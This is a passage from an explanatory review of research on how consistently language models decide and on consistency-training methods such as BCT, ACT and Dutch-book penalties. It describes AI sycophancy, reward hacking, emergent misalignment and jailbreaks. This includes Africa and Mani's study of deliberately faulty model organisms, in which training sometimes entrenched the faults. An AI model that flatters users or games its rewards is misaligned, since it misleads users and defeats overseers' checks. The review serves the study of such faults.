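where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the model chose each action equally often in both stories, and 0 means that its choices did not overlap at all. By the rates in the table, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 on the prisoner's dilemma and 1 on harmony. As a precaution against overstating the effect, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrink every shortfall from 1 by 30%. Their resulting averages are 0.97 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for LLaMa-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4. The most consistent model was thus GPT-3.5, which usually picked the worse option in harmony under both stories.

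### Two prompts about a vote

In a much larger experiment, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine being a person who must choose A or B. The "instrumental" prompt describes what happens to the person choosing, who survives by choosing A but dies by choosing B if fewer than half of people choose B. The "cooperative" prompt describes what happens to the group. Everyone survives if most people choose B, but those who chose B die if most choose A.

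Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the instrumental prompt and 68.8% of answers to the cooperative one, or 4.5% and 76.5% excluding refusals and other unusable answers. Every usable answer from the Claude models was A on the instrumental prompt and B on the cooperative one. DeepSeek's models changed least, with their share of B answers rising from 25% to 35%.

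Wang and Zhang describe the prompts as logically equivalent, but neither covers every case:

| Your choice and the result | Instrumental prompt | Cooperative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A, and most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| A, and most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| B, and most choose A | You die | You die |
| B, and most choose B | Not stated | You survive |
| B, and the vote is tied | Not stated | Not stated |

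Most readers would probably assume, as Wang and Zhang do, that people survive unless the prompt gives a reason for them to die. Under that assumption, the two prompts describe the same game. But the instrumental prompt doesn't mention that choosing B could save anyone, so a reader has to work that out.

Wang and Zhang's description of B as the "pro-social" choice is also doubtful. If everyone chooses A, nobody dies. Choosing B helps others only if some of them will also choose B, so the decision depends on what people are likely to do. Someone who thinks the other voters have also read that "everyone will survive" if B wins could reasonably expect more of them to choose it. Wording had a very large effect on these choices, a gap of 64.5 points, but some of that effect may therefore be reasonable. The experiment also used only one version of each prompt, so it can't separate the effect of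 cooperative language from the effect of these particular sentences.

### Gains, losses and bare mathematics

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) updates the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students. Its four scenarios involve an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with 600 people or other units at risk (thousands of dollars for the fund). The safe option saves a third of them, and the risky one saves all or none. Each scenario has one version that describes what would be saved and another that describes what would be lost.

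All six models chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 50 for Tversky and Kahneman's students. The researchers then let the models read up to four short notes on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. But most of the notes counted against the gamble, which gave the models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the wording mattered less.

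When rewording a problem changes a model's advice, it often changes how definite the answer is. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports 6,644 sets of answers from seven models, with each set covering the same probability described as a gain, as a loss and neutrally. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 sets (32.4%). In 1,301 of those, it went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

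A model's choice can also stay the same while the probability behind it changes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, the commercial model from the previous section that returns probabilities. In one scenario, Jev preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble in all 1,000 runs, whether the wording was about gains or losses. But loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by about 11 percentage points on average, a shift that comparing only the choices would have missed.

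Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, looked for the cause by removing the words. Five models read stories with three options: a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three are worth 0.5 points on average. In the loss versions, the points usually stood for losses prevented. The effect of the wording varied greatly with the story's subject. In a story about a sports final, models took the riskiest option 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. In a story about changing careers, they chose safer options in the loss version, and in one about a company merger, the wording made little difference.

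The sports result is weaker evidence than it looks because the two versions are different problems, even though their options use the same numbers. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind. Half a point could win a tied game but is useless to a team losing by 15, and GPT-4o's explanation of its choice included this reasoning.

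Payne then gave two of the models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the same options in mathematical notation, with a starting position either at zero or below it. The framing effect disappeared. When the models could call the options equally good, they did so in 396 of 400 runs. When they had to pick one, they always picked the certain gain, regardless of the starting position.

Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories, not from an inability to calculate. o3's results support this, since it worked out the average payoffs in about 85% of its military decisions yet still tended to take more risks under loss wording. But the mathematical prompt, unlike the stories, also defined the value of an outcome as the number of points gained. That amounts to an instruction to ignore risk, which may explain why the models called the options equal. It doesn't explain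 why the starting position still made no difference when the models were forced to choose, because a player who ignores risk could pick any of the three options. Those forced choices are better evidence that the effect came from the story, though they come from only two models.

### Opposite sides of a controversy

Many decisions have no payoffs to calculate. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on public controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. A model with a stable view would accept one of these premises and reject the other.

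Another language model rates how far the two answers agree, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the benchmark converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100. A model can earn full marks by setting out the arguments on each side in both answers without endorsing either. Refusing one prompt earns half marks and refusing both earns full marks, so a model that refused everything would score 100.

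In the current version of the study, Gupta and colleagues report consistency from about 10% to about 80%, with only Claude models reaching high levels. In the first version, from October 2025, scores ranged from 7 to 69. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, but it refused at least one prompt in 46% of pairs. Refusals don't explain its lead, because its average would be about 71 without those pairs, and GPT-4o, which almost never refused, scored 25.

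A model may also score low because it is following instructions. The prompts ask it to explain one side, and it may treat that as a request to make the best case for that side. The lowest-scoring model, which was trained only to predict text, went along with whatever premise it was given. Gupta and colleagues worry that users' beliefs could come to depend on how they happen to phrase a question. Their benchmark doesn't assess whether a model's values are good. A later section discusses whether moral answers should be consistent at all.

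### Are more capable models more consistent?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before answering, decide more consistently than ordinary conversational models. It tested 20 models on pairs of gambles. The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models. Several open models exist in both forms, and comparing them suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

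Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models were insensitive to gains and losses, but they tested different outcomes rather than the same outcomes described differently. For example, their gain version offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and their loss version offered an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. They counted a model as consistent if it chose the gamble in one version and the certain option in the other. Someone who cares only about averages would take the gamble in the gain version and the certain loss in the loss version, because the gamble averages 4,000 either way. A cautious person might take the certain option both times and would get the lowest possible consistency score, even though their attitude to risk was the same in both versions.

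Reasoning was also associated with smaller effects in Wang and Zhang's voting experiment, where the gap between the two prompts was about 25 points in responses with reasoning switched on and 76 points in the rest. Wang and Zhang grouped existing responses rather than running each model with and without reasoning, so other differences between the models may be partly responsible. In Payne's stories, reasoning models were no less susceptible to framing than the others.

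On VAL-Bench, reasoning raised the largest Qwen3 model's score from 43 to 57 but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. Newer OpenAI models did no better than older ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27, GPT-4o 25, the chat version of GPT-5 19, and GPT-5 with reasoning 26. Reasoning may help most when a calculation can settle the answer, which is possible for choices between gambles but not for questions about sweatshops.

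The models in these comparisons were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The newest OpenAI model that Ge and colleagues tested was GPT-5.1. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their experiment in November 2026, but they used models from 2024 and 2025 and turned off Gemini's reasoning so that all six would answer directly.

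## How are models trained to answer consistently?

Developers usually train a model by scoring one answer at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt comes with a chosen answer, and training makes the model more likely to give it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method compares an answer with the model's answers to other prompts. For example, one user might ask "The bridge will be on time, right?" and another might ask "The bridge will be late, right?" If the model answers yes to both, and the people scoring it prefer agreeable answers, both answers will get high scores even though they contradict each other.

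If every score rewarded the truth, the answers would become consistent, because true answers can't contradict each other. But nobody knows the truth about every question, and much of a model's training consists of predicting text by people who disagree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that predicting such text perfectly can make a model's answers inconsistent. Suppose half of all text about the bridge comes from an optimist who always says it will be on time, and half from a pessimist who always says it will be late. The optimist writes formally 80% of the time and the pessimist 20%. A perfect predictor then gives "on time" a probability of 80% after a formal prompt and 20% after an informal one. A trader could buy a ticket on "on time" for 20p, sell one for 80p, and keep 60p whatever happened.

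Training on more text of the same kind would not close this gap, because a formal style in that text is evidence about who is writing, even though a user's formal style is not evidence about the bridge.

### Scoring answers as a group

Pres and colleagues propose adding a second score, for how well the answers fit together. Training then looks for

max over θ of [ L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)] ]

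The symbol θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L(θ) is the ordinary score for single answers. The x's are related questions, and the y's are the model's answers to them. The consistency score from the first section, φ, is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they clash. E means the average over the answers the model might give. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. If a model contradicts itself on a pair of questions 42% of the time and λ is 2, the penalty is 0.84.

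The penalty is "soft" because a model can still contradict itself if doing so improves L by enough to outweigh the penalty. A developer could forbid contradictions, but standard training methods can't enforce this, so the system would have to discard contradictory answers after generating them.

To apply the soft penalty, Pres and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with φ as the reward. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this approach to business advice. The aim is to give users of different genders, for example, the same information. A simpler option is to hold one answer fixed and train the model to match it on the other question.

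### Training on the model's own unbiased answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, take the simpler option. They applied their method, known as BCT, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark in which the user suggests that a particular option, picked at random, is right.
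3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the altered question with the recorded reasoning and answer.

The suggested option is chosen at random because, if it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. None of the steps requires knowing the correct answer. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 training examples of this kind and mixed in 10,000 general instructions to keep the model from getting worse at following instructions.

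They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. On new sets of questions, this effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3. It also fell to 16 points in a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions, so some of the drop came from extra training alone.

The training also reduced the average effect of eight other biases from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. For example, when the user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned half of its correct answers before the training and 17% afterwards. But when it judged which of two texts was better, it still changed its verdict about half the time if their order changed. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing remark for the model to ignore.

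Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control scored 61.1%, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning in general. The drop was larger, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, which suggests that it sometimes ignored remarks it should have followed.

### Matching internal states

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduce activation consistency training (ACT), which makes these numbers similar whether or not the prompt contains a biasing remark. It minimises

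average over t and l of ‖h(t, l, biased prompt) − h₀(t, l, clean prompt)‖²

where h is the list of activations at token t and layer l in the model during training, h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model, and the double bars measure the distance between them. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end, because training on every token was unstable. ACT needs no recorded answer, since it deals only with how the model reads the prompt.

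To see whether this could work, the researchers first copied activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the biased prompt. The model resisted the user's wrong suggestion in 86% of cases, up from 49%. They then trained several Google models with each method. Each cell in this table shows how often the model resisted a wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy when there was no suggestion.

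| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Both methods worked well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, the strongest of the three, BCT gained about three points, while ACT's gain was within the margin of error and it lowered the model's accuracy by 2.5 points. The source of the target answers also mattered. Training Gemini on the answers that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 66.4%.

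They applied the same methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They trained the model to respond to the jailbreak as it did to the plain request, which it refused. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT cut it to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. On one set of these requests, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

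Irpan and colleagues trained only on cases where the model had refused the plain request, because otherwise they might have taught it to be consistently unsafe. (The next section covers training that strengthens bad behaviour.)

### Using fresh answers at every step

In BCT, the recorded answers stay the same throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then memorise the surface of those texts. In their alternative, the model writes a new answer to the biased prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Each token then gets a score:

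δ = log P(token | answer so far, biased prompt) − log P₀(token | answer so far, clean prompt)

The probability P comes from the model in training, and P₀ comes from the frozen copy. Suppose a user remarks that the bridge is bound to be late. At some point in its answer, the model has a 60% chance of writing "late", while the copy, which has not seen the remark, has a 10% chance. If the model writes "late", δ is log 6, or about 1.8. Training lowers the average δ, so it makes "late" less likely at that point.

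Across three models, the new method reduced the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers reduced it to 11.2%. Han and colleagues also trained an attacking model to find jailbreaks against each defended model. Models trained with the new method withstood about 99% of these attacks. For models trained on recorded answers, the paper reports 87% in its abstract but about 95% in its results, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

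The benefit of fresh answers was clearer for general ability. Training against sycophancy with recorded answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. With fresh answers, its scores stayed within about 7 points of the originals. However, writing and scoring new answers at every step takes extra computing.

The same method can also give the frozen copy more information than the model in training. In one experiment, the copy's prompt included a safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The model in training did not get this fact but had to match the copy's response to a recipe request. On questions about other areas of safety, fresh answers worked better than recorded ones for two models and about equally well for a third.

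### Does one kind of consistency lead to another?

Chua and colleagues tested whether a model trained to ignore users' suggestions would also be less sensitive to wording. They asked it 600 questions in ten wordings each and measured the spread of its answers as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 0 if all ten wordings get the same answer and 1 if the answers split evenly between two options. The average was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after. The control model also scored 1.10, so training against sycophancy neither helped nor particularly hurt consistency. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

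Training on paraphrases can make models more consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns models that score how well a sequence of actions carries out a written instruction. One such model became more consistent and more accurate after training with a penalty for changing its score when only the wording of the instruction changed. Averaging its scores over several paraphrases also helped, but required several runs for each judgement.

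Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied transfer between more varied problems. They also tried two new training targets inside the model. One is *attention*, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other is the activations of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one. Both targets worked better than BCT on sycophancy. On average across five models, matching attention reduced the effect of users' suggestions to about 2% of its original size, and matching MLP activations reduced it to 19%.

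But all the methods that match internal states worsened what Gautam and colleagues call frustration, where a model produces increasingly distressed text after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT nearly eliminated it. The researchers think the internal methods failed because frustration develops over the course of the model's replies, and these methods match how the model processes the shared part of two prompts.

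They then trained Gemma 3 27B on one problem at a time and tested it on the others. Lower numbers are better in every column:

| Training | Effect of user's suggestion (1 = original size) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, matching MLP activations | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

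Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce jailbreaks on this model. Training against frustration made jailbreaks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. All these results come from one model, and the rows use different methods, so they don't establish which problems generally go together. But they show that training for one kind of consistency can make another problem worse.

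### Dutch books as a training penalty

The methods described so far train a model to give the same answer to equivalent questions. To enforce other rules, such as the rule for negation, Dragonevskiy experimented with a training penalty that Andrews proposed. The penalty is the profit that a Dutch book could make from the model's forecasts.

Finding the best possible Dutch book becomes impractical as statements multiply, because each new statement can double the number of outcomes to check. Dragonevskiy therefore limits, or *bounds*, the trader to bets on a few statements at once. In the main experiments, the trader can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats (a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English). With the total stake limited to 1, the guaranteed profits are

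|p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2 and |p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities in the two formats. The forecaster who gave 90% to "finished by 30 June" and 30% to "still unfinished on 1 July" would incur a penalty of 0.1. Training minimises the ordinary error on factual questions plus λ times the trader's profit.

In the first experiment, with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the typical profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after ordinary fine-tuning. But in two of the four runs, the model became useless, doing no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that this could happen if the model gave 50% to everything, or if it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth. In either case it incurred almost no penalty, like the ignorant and dogmatic forecasters described earlier.

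The second experiment added an accuracy term, the Brier score on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the model's accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. One run clearly went wrong, and another narrowly missed the threshold for success. A later experiment used the accuracy term alone, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Trader's profit | Ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy term only | Accuracy term and Dutch-book penalty |
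|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The accuracy term accounted for part of the improvement on negation, but only the Dutch-book penalty made answers agree across formats. Training with both terms also improved consistency on a rule the model had not trained on: if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average profit on such chains from 0.0036 to 0.020, while training with both terms lowered it to 0.0015.

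These models are small and answer questions built from templates, and the fix depends on knowing some of the right answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of the model failed badly in one of four runs with the same settings, though four further runs with adjusted settings all succeeded. Dragonevskiy found that this larger model, before any training, gave probabilities near 0% or 100% to most statements, so the low Dutch-book profits against it were partly a sign of overconfidence.

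Someone also has to tell the trader which statements are logically connected, and that would be hard to do for ordinary text. In another experiment, a small neural network had to choose among genuine bets and decoys that couldn't guarantee a profit, without being told which was which. It learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine bets, up from about 50%.

### Practical objections

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that consistency training only replaces one difficult task with another, because developers have to decide which questions are related and how their answers should fit together instead of writing good answers. They reply that it is much easier to see that two answers clash than to write a consistent one, and that language models can do much of the checking. This is plausible for paraphrases and negations, but less so for looser relations, where a badly chosen rule can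 penalise correct answers, as with the bridge that opens in neither May nor June.

They also expect some models to become consistent without being useful. A model that answers every question about the bridge with "it depends on many factors" will never contradict itself. They suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Dragonevskiy's failed runs show that this problem can occur and that an accuracy term greatly reduces it. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise adds a term for correct answers to yes-or-no questions about medical images, so that the model can't satisfy the consistency term with a trivial solution.

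Another objection is that researchers have often built symmetries into the design of AI systems, only for larger systems without them to do as well or better. Pres and colleagues reply that they constrain only a model's answers and leave its design alone. This avoids restricting what the model can learn, but larger models may still become consistent without special training.

They mostly leave open the objection that consistency training may make a model worse at tasks where it should respond to context. They say researchers still need to find out when the training makes a model robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid. They argue that some loss of accuracy could be worth accepting in high-stakes work if the model became easier to predict and audit. That argument is weaker if the model loses its ability to respond to evidence, a possibility that a later section examines.

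## Can consistency training strengthen bad behaviour?

The methods above mostly use a model's own behaviour as the target, so they work only if that behaviour is already good. Suppose a model calls every bridge design it is shown excellent, however the request is worded. The model is already consistent, and training it on its own answers would only reinforce the flattery. In their work on jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only requests that the model had refused when they were worded plainly.

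In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly.

### Models with a deliberate fault

Africa and Mani used *model organisms*, which in AI research are models that researchers have fine-tuned to show a particular fault so that they can study it. The table shows the four faults and the average rate of each before consistency training.

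| Fault | Training that caused it | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | About 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks | 24 tasks that can be gamed, such as by choosing a lenient grader | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment (narrow bad training that causes bad behaviour in general) | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
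| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant clue) | About 2,000 restaurant reviews where mentions of ambience went with good ratings | Reviews that break this pattern | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors | Similar problems where the user suggests a wrong answer | 78% |

The researchers used seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the five smaller models five times on each fault and the two largest once, which produced 108 organisms. They then put each organism through consistency training and measured how much its fault rate changed.

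They use the term "consistency training" more broadly than the previous section did. Of their seven methods, only BCT and ACT train a model to treat a prompt with a biasing remark like one without it. The other five prepare the organism's own answers for ordinary fine-tuning:

- *Self-confidence* generates three answers and keeps the one whose tokens the model considered most likely.
- *Diverse decoding* generates three answers in different ways, and a separate model picks the best.
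- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- *Self-refinement* asks the model to improve its first draft.
- *Self-rewarding* asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the answer.

Many developers already use related techniques. Africa and Mani note that the training of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 included generating several answers and keeping the best.

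### When picking the best answer makes things worse

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt get a high score and half get a low one. If 40% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones show the fault, the overall rate is 30%. Now suppose the model writes two answers and keeps the one with the higher score. There is a 75% chance that at least one scores high, so the rate among the answers it keeps is

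0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

With three answers, the chance of at least one high score is 87.5%, and the fault rate rises to 37.5%. With more answers it approaches 40%. If the fault instead appears in 20% of high-scoring answers and 40% of low-scoring ones, keeping the higher-scoring of two answers lowers the rate to 25%.

Africa and Mani prove the general version. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault, and let S* be the highest of k independent scores. Then

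P(chosen answer shows the fault) = E[η(S*)]

where E means the average. The highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, because the chance that all k are below some threshold is the chance for one score multiplied by itself k times. If η rises with the score, choosing the highest therefore makes the fault more common, and a larger k makes it more common still. If η falls as the score rises, the opposite happens. If η rises and then falls, the result doesn't settle the direction. It also covers only the chosen answers, not how a model behaves after training on them.

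*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has a similar result for scores from a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. If bad answers are over-represented among those with the highest scores, picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes bad ones more common.

### Results by fault and method

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. Negative numbers are improvements. The last row covers all methods and also includes the 70-billion-parameter models.

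| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
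| Share of runs in which the fault fell | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, while sycophancy usually did not. Spurious correlation showed no overall pattern, although BCT and ACT moved it in opposite directions. Results also varied widely between models. The best method cut reward hacking by 61 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by less than one point in GPT-OSS-20B.

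Under the five methods that prepare answers for fine-tuning, sycophancy rose by about 4 points on average across the five smaller models. Nearly all of that rise came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in that model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version. The share of runs in which sycophancy fell may also exaggerate the problem, because a run with no change counts against the training, and an organism that already agreed with the user almost every time had little room to get worse.

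The large falls under BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, models scored about 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, which is close to guessing. After the other methods they scored about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat. (The paper's MMLU results for individual base models do not fit these averages, so the exact scores are uncertain.)

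Results differed again for the largest models, where reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22. These runs came from only two organisms per fault, so they are weak evidence about how model size affects the results in general. They do support Africa and Mani's advice to repeat safety tests after consistency training, and to run them on a model of the size the developer plans to release.

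Reducing one fault may also make a model less safe in other ways. On StrongREJECT, a test that gives higher scores for complying with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The paper's main text describes this result as greater compliance, but one appendix passage describes it as an improvement in safety.

### Is selection responsible?

In one of several further experiments to find out why the faults changed, Africa and Mani varied the number of answers available for selection from 1 to 16, using Llama-3.1-8B organisms trained to hack rewards. With only one answer there was nothing to select, yet reward hacking still fell by 15–22%, depending on the method. More answers did not reliably help, and with two or four, diverse decoding made reward hacking more common.

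They also estimated η by dividing answers into ten groups by score. In most cases, the fault rate varied by less than 10 points across the groups. If η is flat, selection should make little difference, so something else must have caused most of the change.

As a control, they trained organisms on their single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by an average of 0.8 points. Retraining on self-generated answers can therefore reduce these faults without any consistency method. Such retraining doesn't explain the whole effect, since diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking by about 30 points more than the control did.

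The cause of the rise in sycophancy is less clear. In the control, sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points, and Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection caused the rise under the other methods. But self-refinement and self-rewarding, which raised it most among the five answer-preparing methods, do not choose between answers, and sycophancy fell slightly on average under diverse decoding, which does. In direct comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse. When a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

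The effect also depended on which model wrote the training answers. Replacing half of them with answers from an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39%, plausibly because the unmodified model had not learned to reward hack. But using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%, and Africa and Mani can only guess why.

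After retraining, sycophancy rose from 78%, while emergent misalignment fell from 18% and reward hacking from 76%. If retraining simply strengthened whatever a model does most often, reward hacking should have risen too. Africa and Mani suggest that it fell because it was less stable than sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied a great deal. When the researchers compared the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter one, the difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

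This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to related prompts. The explanation also fits the case of spurious correlation poorly, because a model that treats any mention of ambience as praise is following a simple and stable rule, yet consistency training did not generally strengthen that rule.

### Why other studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues used both BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that both raised it on average. The two studies differ in several ways:

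| | Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ordinary Gemma and Gemini models | Models fine-tuned to agree with users |
| Clean prompt | A multiple-choice question | A request to find a greatest common divisor |
| Biased prompt | The same question with a remark favouring a wrong option | A user's wrong answer and a request to check it |
| Measure | How often the model chose the user's wrong option | How often another model judged that it had agreed with the user's wrong answer |

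Africa and Mani's sycophantic organisms come from *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). The training data for these organisms contains no examples of sycophancy. Some users ask for a greatest common divisor, while others propose a correct one and ask whether it is right. The model learns to confirm whatever users propose, including wrong answers and claims about other subjects. How strongly it learns this varies widely between training runs.

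Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to differences in the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers the clean prompt well, so matching that answer improves its behaviour. A sycophantic organism may answer even the clean prompt badly, and training would then spread the fault. This explanation is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit their example. Their clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without mentioning anyone's opinion, so the model has no opinion to agree with.

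The rise under BCT and ACT may therefore have other causes. Azarbal and colleagues counted a model as sycophantic only if it could answer the question correctly when asked directly. Africa and Mani counted every agreement with a wrong answer, so a model that had lost the ability to calculate could look more sycophantic. The pairs of prompts may also have contributed. Irpan and colleagues compared activations over the text that ends both prompts, usually the whole question. In Africa and Mani's examples, the two prompts end differently, so ACT would either have almost nothing to compare or force the model to process different words alike, which could damage the model.

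Other studies of ordinary models support Irpan and colleagues' result. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two instruction-following models with four methods, including BCT and ACT. All four made the models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. (A later section covers what happened when the suggestion was right.) In the study by Gautam and colleagues, which Africa also co-authored, two methods that match internal states reduced sycophancy more than BCT did.

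Consistency training does not always make a deliberate fault worse, either. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT on models whose training had left them prone to misbehave in response to particular prompts, and it reduced this misbehaviour. If the models behaved well on the clean prompts, BCT could have extended that good behaviour to the triggering prompts, which would explain the result.

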